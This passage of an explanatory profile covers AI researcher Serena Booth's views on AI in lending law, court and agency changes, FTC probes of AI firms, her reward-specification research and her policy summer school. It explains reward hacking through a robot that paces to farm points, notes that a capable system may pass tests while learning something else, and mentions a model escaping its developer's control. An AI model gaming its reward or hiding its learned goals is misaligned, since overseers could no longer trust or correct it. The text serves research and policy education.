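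Disparate impact doctrine is especially useful for AI because it does not require proof that the lender meant to discriminate. A model trained only to predict repayment may use a postcode or a shopping habit as a proxy for race. As with Wellman's market-manipulating program, it may do so without anyone having intended it. FinRegLab's tests found alternative lending models with smaller gaps between groups, which suggests that machine learning may also make it easier to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, the last step of the argument.

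*Discrimination Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, supports an update, arguing that rules designed for human decisions may be inadequate for AI bias. The Reason Foundation prefers to rely on existing law and points to Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman who was denied an apartment in 2021 after an algorithm marked her as a financial risk. She and another renter sued the screening company, SafeRent, on behalf of a class of 400 people with housing vouchers. Part of their case was a disparate impact claim that SafeRent's scores disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic renters. The foundation's example of why existing law is sufficient therefore relied partly on a doctrine that federal agencies have since been abandoning.

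President Trump told agencies in 2025 to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). In April 2026 the CFPB removed the doctrine from Regulation B, effective 21 July. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC had also stopped enforcing it.

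The CFPB's main argument, summarised in WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording that supports disparate impact claims under some other discrimination laws. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex without mentioning effects, but regulators had read it more broadly for decades. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* described the new position as the first of its kind in nearly 50 years and reported roughly 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed.

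The CFPB expects lenders to save on compliance and perhaps pass some of the savings on. It also acknowledged that some consumers may have less legal protection or more trouble getting credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The change does not affect the separate Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015. Mortgage applicants can therefore still try bringing such claims in court, but people refused a car loan or a credit card cannot.

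Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second in October 2026, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* and Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, argues that credit discrimination persists in "new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced products.

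### What the end of Chevron deference changed

Those lawsuits will go before judges who no longer have to defer to the CFPB. Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, had obliged judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a law even if another seemed better. The Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They can still treat an agency's view as persuasive. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, but judges then check that the agency has stayed within it.

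According to Booth's abstract, agencies "formerly had assumed authority to interpret ambiguous legislation". Agencies still have to interpret ambiguous laws to enforce them, but courts no longer defer to their interpretations.

This makes technology-agnostic law less predictable when its wording is vague. A judge can see without an agency's help that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires "specific reasons", but it is much less obvious whether an algorithmic hiring score counts as a consumer report. A regulator that says it does can now lose in court even if its reading is reasonable. Supporters of the ruling reply that interpreting statutes is a judge's job, and that under Chevron the law could change whenever the presidency did. The CFPB's reversal on disparate impact illustrates their complaint. The ruling also restrains agencies that want less regulation, since the CFPB's narrower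 reading gets no deference either. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

### Contesting decisions and protecting data

Booth also wants consumers to be able to understand and contest decisions made with AI. Existing law offers only part of this. The applicant in the points example would learn that debt was the main problem, but not how much to pay off. If the debt figure came from a credit report and was wrong, the applicant could dispute it. If the figure was correct but the model gave it too much weight, neither credit law would entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision. European data protection law includes a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. A similar American right would give applicants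 more than an adverse action notice does, but lenders would have to pay for the reviews, and a reviewer who can't understand the model may approve its output without questioning it.

Booth suggests assigning data protection to either a new agency or a new bureau within the FTC. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill for a separate agency in 2020, and a bipartisan privacy bill in 2022 would have created a privacy bureau at the FTC. A bureau would be quicker to set up because the FTC already handles privacy cases. A separate agency could concentrate on data, but would need its own staff, budget and legal powers. In either case, Congress would have to decide what rules the new body enforces. A bureau created without a new privacy law would add staff but leave the FTC's powers mostly unchanged.

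### Enforcement since 2025

Booth's argument that AI is already regulated depends on someone enforcing existing laws, and the CFPB has been trying to enforce them less. In its May 2025 notice, it promised to cut enforcement back to what statutes require, because the FTC, the Justice Department and the states had overlapping powers. That same month, it withdrew its broad interpretation of the states' powers. Its 2026 rule on small-business lending also dropped a requirement to report the reasons for refusing credit, which will make patterns in refusals harder to spot.

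Courts have prevented deeper cuts. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's workforce (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a judge ruled that an earlier attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

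The FTC has begun to use its general consumer protection powers on AI developers. It can act against deceptive practices, which mislead consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (October 2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

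The investigation is a harder test of Booth's claim than lending is. Lenders have an explicit duty to give reasons, but the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which Congress granted in 1938, does not impose a duty on companies to build safe AI. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. If an AI agent damaged a stranger's computer system and the company had made no promises about it, the agency would probably have to argue unfairness and show substantial injury to consumers. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

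## What Booth says about moving between research and policy

In a profile that Harvard SEAS published during her doctorate, Booth recalled that while working at Google she began to worry about "the level of power that Google had" and her own responsibility as an employee. After two years she left for a PhD at MIT because she wanted to study ways of managing such power rather than just "participate in it".

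In her interview with Brown CS, Booth gives a smaller example from the same job. Parents filed bug reports because a search for "dinosaurs" didn't bring up the pterodactyl, which is a pterosaur and not a dinosaur. Google could give them the answer they expected or the correct one. Booth called this case "mostly insignificant", but said that broader questions about how people find and use information soon become difficult and "need policy interventions". Even in this case, a product team was deciding what many people would learn, and the only outside check Booth mentions is the parents' complaints.

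At MIT, Booth taught a summer ethics class for undergraduates and became interested in algorithms that make important decisions about people. The Harvard profile gives the example of whether someone qualifies for a bank loan, and years later she joined the Senate committee that oversees lending law. She also led the MIT Science Policy Initiative, a student group that visits Congress. At the time, she hoped to become a computer science professor who also advised the government, so that regulators would better understand robots and AI. She has since done both, first working in the Senate and then becoming a professor.

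Booth has given more than one account of how she became interested in policy. The Bay Area Science notice for her Berkeley talk traces her interest to her research on controlling AI systems, while the Brown interview traces it to Google. The Harvard profile supports the Google account, since it dates her worries about corporate power to before the PhD. Both accounts could easily be true, and the notice may emphasize research because the talk was for an audience at an institute for theoretical computer science.

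### From reward functions to governance

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually take the reward function as given and look for behaviour that scores well. Booth told Brown CS that this assumption is "patently false". Somebody has to write the function, and when she studied how experts do it, she found systematic errors.

Even a sensible designer can go wrong. Suppose a robot must carry a parcel to a door eight steps away. The designer awards 1 point for each step towards the door, nothing for a step away from it, and 10 points for delivery, which ends the task. A robot that walks straight there earns 18 points. A robot that paces back and forth earns 50 in its first hundred steps and keeps earning until it delivers the parcel. The designer judged each step separately, but the learning algorithm maximises the total. Deducting a point for each step away fixes this mistake, because pacing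 then earns nothing.

Systematic errors recur from one designer to the next, unlike random slips, so a better method might prevent many of them at once. Booth told Brown CS that she wants to build tools to help with this. In 2025 she and several colleagues, led by Calarina Muslimani of the University of Alberta, won an award at a reinforcement learning conference for a paper on a "reward alignment metric" for people who design reward functions.

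In the 2025 abstract, Booth set out a research programme to "specify, inspect, comprehend, and govern" the behaviour of AI systems. Writing the reward function is only part of that programme. In earlier work on inspection, she and her MIT colleagues developed Bayes-TrEx, a tool that searches for cases in which a neural network shows a behaviour the researcher has named. A researcher could use it to find images that are ambiguous to a classifier, for instance, and check whether they are ambiguous to people too. The group also adapted the tool to find scenes in which a robot does worse than people expect. On comprehension, Booth studied how to present long logical formulas so that people understand them, and how people learn what a robot can and can't do.

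According to the abstract, governing AI "necessarily requires" knowing the law, including government procurement, fiduciary duty and tort. Booth gives no examples, but each area might apply to AI. A government buying an AI system can insist on tests before it pays. A financial adviser with a fiduciary duty must put the client first, even if the adviser's software favours funds that pay higher commissions. Tort law decides who must compensate someone injured by a badly specified robot.

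Booth regards specification research and policy as parts of one programme. She told Brown CS that AI policy would be "an integral part" of her research there, and her biography at the Berkman Klein Center lists the governance of AI systems alongside specifications. She doesn't explain in the abstract or the Brown interview how the discovery about reward functions should affect lawmaking.

Treating a statute as a kind of specification is an inference from Booth's work, and the comparison has limits. A lender that ticks the nearest reason on a standard form, for example, can appear to obey the duty to explain a refusal while telling the applicant very little, much as the pacing robot collects points without delivering the parcel. But a learning algorithm pursues whatever the function rewards, while a judge can read a statute in light of its purpose, and many companies will follow a rule's spirit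 without being forced to.

Booth came closer to joining the two subjects in an October 2025 Bluesky post, written when she was about to join a conference panel to lament "indirect and inscrutable content moderation through RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the usual version of RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. If the raters dislike certain content, the chatbot learns to avoid it. The company may have given its raters written guidelines, but the chatbot learns from their ratings, so nobody can look up the rule it follows. By calling this content moderation, Booth treated a technical way of specifying behaviour as a decision about what people may read. In another post a month later, she suggested that survey science and demography already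 offer better ways to collect people's preferences.

### Booth's advice to computer scientists

Booth complained that computer scientists often overlook government as a career, and she wanted to help students work out where they could have the most impact. She doesn't tell them to avoid industry, and in the Brown interview she strongly disputed the common academic view that industry work is less intellectually fulfilling.

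According to Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service*, less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in North America go into government. The figure doesn't show how many of the others never considered government and how many couldn't get in. The AAAS programme has drawn far more applicants for its AI places than it can accept, so plenty of scientists are willing to spend a year working for Congress.

Researchers who move into policy may struggle to stay in Congress longer. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that committees employ just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart blames the shortage for narrow bills, heavy reliance on lobbyists and investigations that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing made for social media. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House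 in January 2027, has promised that Congress will act as a check on the executive branch, but Lenhart found no plan to rebuild congressional staff among his priorities. Booth's advice will help more people if Congress creates permanent jobs for them.

The fellows Wagstaff lists from the 2023 cohort came from varied backgrounds. Booth had just finished a doctorate, while Soribel Feliz had worked for Microsoft, Meta and the State Department. Cynthia Bailey came from Stanford, Rebecca Voglewede from a federal institute for research on deafness, and Eoghan Stafford from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Wagstaff, who came from NASA, ended up advising on space and aviation bills as well as AI, so an office that takes on an AI specialist may well give them other scientific work too.

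Booth gave Brown CS a narrow definition of advocacy, "finding people who have the levers of change, and bringing them concrete proposals". She was talking about making computing more diverse, but the definition also works for AI policy. Her proposal on mortgage regulation meets it because she names an agency and a power it lacks that Congress could grant. Her call to update disparate impact law doesn't, at least in the abstract, where she doesn't specify what the new rule should be.

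She also argued on Bluesky in August 2025 that whistleblowers need incentives as well as protections, and that policymakers should borrow those incentives from finance. She linked to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Booth presumably had AI companies in mind. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again, and a large payment would help. The model would need adapting, because the SEC's awards depend on penalties and a company that conceals a dangerous result may not have broken any law that carries one.

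### The AI Policy Summer School

Booth founded a summer school at Brown in 2025 to teach technical students how policy works. The university's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) hosts the programme. CNTR's *Brown leads the charge in tech & AI policy education* (2025) traces the idea to her time leading the MIT student group and her work in the Senate. In that piece, Booth said that many people were trying to teach policymakers about AI, but few were trying to teach technical experts about policy.

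More than 270 people applied for the summer school's first session. The sixteen participants were eleven graduate students, three undergraduates and two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brown CS's *CNTR's AI Policy Summer School Teaches The Nation's Top Students* (2025). The same article calls the school the first of its kind worldwide. That claim depends on a narrow definition, since Stanford had launched summer fellowships in technology ethics and policy in 2022.

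The 2025 syllabus, described in Brown CNTR's *CNTR Tech & Policy Summer School*, started with how the US government works. It also covered export controls, consumer protection, government purchasing, audits of AI systems and risks from highly advanced AI. Students studied how well regulation works in banking, aviation and healthcare, and laws outside Congress's control, such as the EU's AI Act. Wagstaff was one of the speakers.

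The students then went to Washington, where they had to arrange and lead their own meetings. They brought "leave-behinds", one-page explanations of why a policy matters and why a legislator's constituents should care. Brown gave priority to applicants from less represented states, so someone with ties to New Mexico would have an advantage over someone from Massachusetts. This makes sense because, as Booth explained in the Watson School's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, each student has a representative and two senators, who usually agree to see a constituent. New Mexico is especially useful because Martin Heinrich, one of its senators, has been a leader in the Senate's work on AI.

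Brown's Watson School of International and Public Affairs co-sponsored the second session. An announcement on the Columbia Economics website gives the dates as 14–24 July 2026. This time there were twenty students, all graduates. They spent the first week at Brown, where Booth opened the course with an overview of AI policy, the Trump administration's actions and bills in Congress. Michael Littman, a Brown computer scientist, discussed the National Science Foundation and how DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative, had affected it. Diana Freed, who researches domestic violence, spoke about AI and sexual extortion. In Washington, most students attended about four meetings each.

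There isn't much evidence yet of what the school achieves. Ro Encarcion, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Brown CNTR that three days there had already produced many research ideas. An anonymous participant wrote in a survey that the school would influence their next career steps. These comments are encouraging, but come from people who had just enjoyed the course. A better test would be how many participants work in government or on policy a few years later, ideally compared with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without that comparison, Brown could take credit for careers that such motivated students would have had anyway.

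Legislative results would be harder to trace, because offices hear about the same kinds of plans from many people. In 2025, for example, the students discussed bipartisan plans to cut red tape for sustainable data centres. Booth told Brown CNTR that the immediate results might be small, such as support for science funding, and that the longer project was to start conversations about how to govern AI. That September she celebrated on Bluesky when a Senate committee held the National Science Foundation's budget steady, though she didn't credit her students. She hopes that former participants will eventually teach others and form "a big network of policy-informed technologists".

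### Booth's outlook for AI

The school also helped Booth recover from the 2024 election. In October 2025 she announced on Bluesky an essay about her "devastation" at the result and how she had rebuilt an optimistic vision for AI scientists in government "through education". The essay opens on the day after the election, with Booth driving back to Washington from Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, her committee's chair, had just lost his seat.

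By July 2025, Booth had become more hopeful about the law itself. She wrote on Bluesky that month that US legal structures were "stronger than I anticipated when I went to work on this issue in Congress". She also wrote that everything was currently broken, and that whether it stayed broken was "on us". She was about to present a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning whose title describes strong consumer protection as "an inalienable defense for AI safety". *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) lists the paper.

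She is less optimistic about competition law. Earlier that month she had shared research showing that language models tend to make the same errors, especially models from the same company and more accurate ones. Booth warned that existing competition laws were "not sufficient" when models' decisions are correlated in this way. If several landlords screen tenants with similar models, the models can make the same mistake about an applicant and shut that person out of all their properties. Similar pricing programs could also keep rents high without an agreement among landlords, and the main US law against price-fixing requires an agreement.

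In 2026 Booth told the Watson School that she was "not fully optimistic" about how AI would develop, but "not fully cynical either". She said a lot depended on getting early attempts at regulation right. She had noticed bipartisan efforts to regulate AI emerging after a public backlash. She also pointed out that the Trump administration had retreated from its initial push for deregulation, with an executive order proposing voluntary government tests of new models before release.

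Booth also takes AI's largest risks seriously. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, she said AI's risks are as "tremendous" as its potential benefits. She called specification design "central to AI safety" and asked how a person can know that a system has learned the intended interpretation of a specification. The pacing robot's error is obvious immediately, but a more capable system might behave as intended in every test and still have learned something else. In September 2026, Booth and CNTR director Suresh Venkatasubramanian discussed growing concern about existential risks in *AI and public policy*, an episode of the Watson School's podcast, Trending Globally.

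The notice for Booth's Berkeley talk calls consumer protection a "first defense", and it is only a partial one. It mostly applies once a company offers a product to the public, so it would do little about a dangerous model that escaped its developer's control before release. Testing before release might catch some of those dangers, but a company could decline it under the executive order that Booth described.
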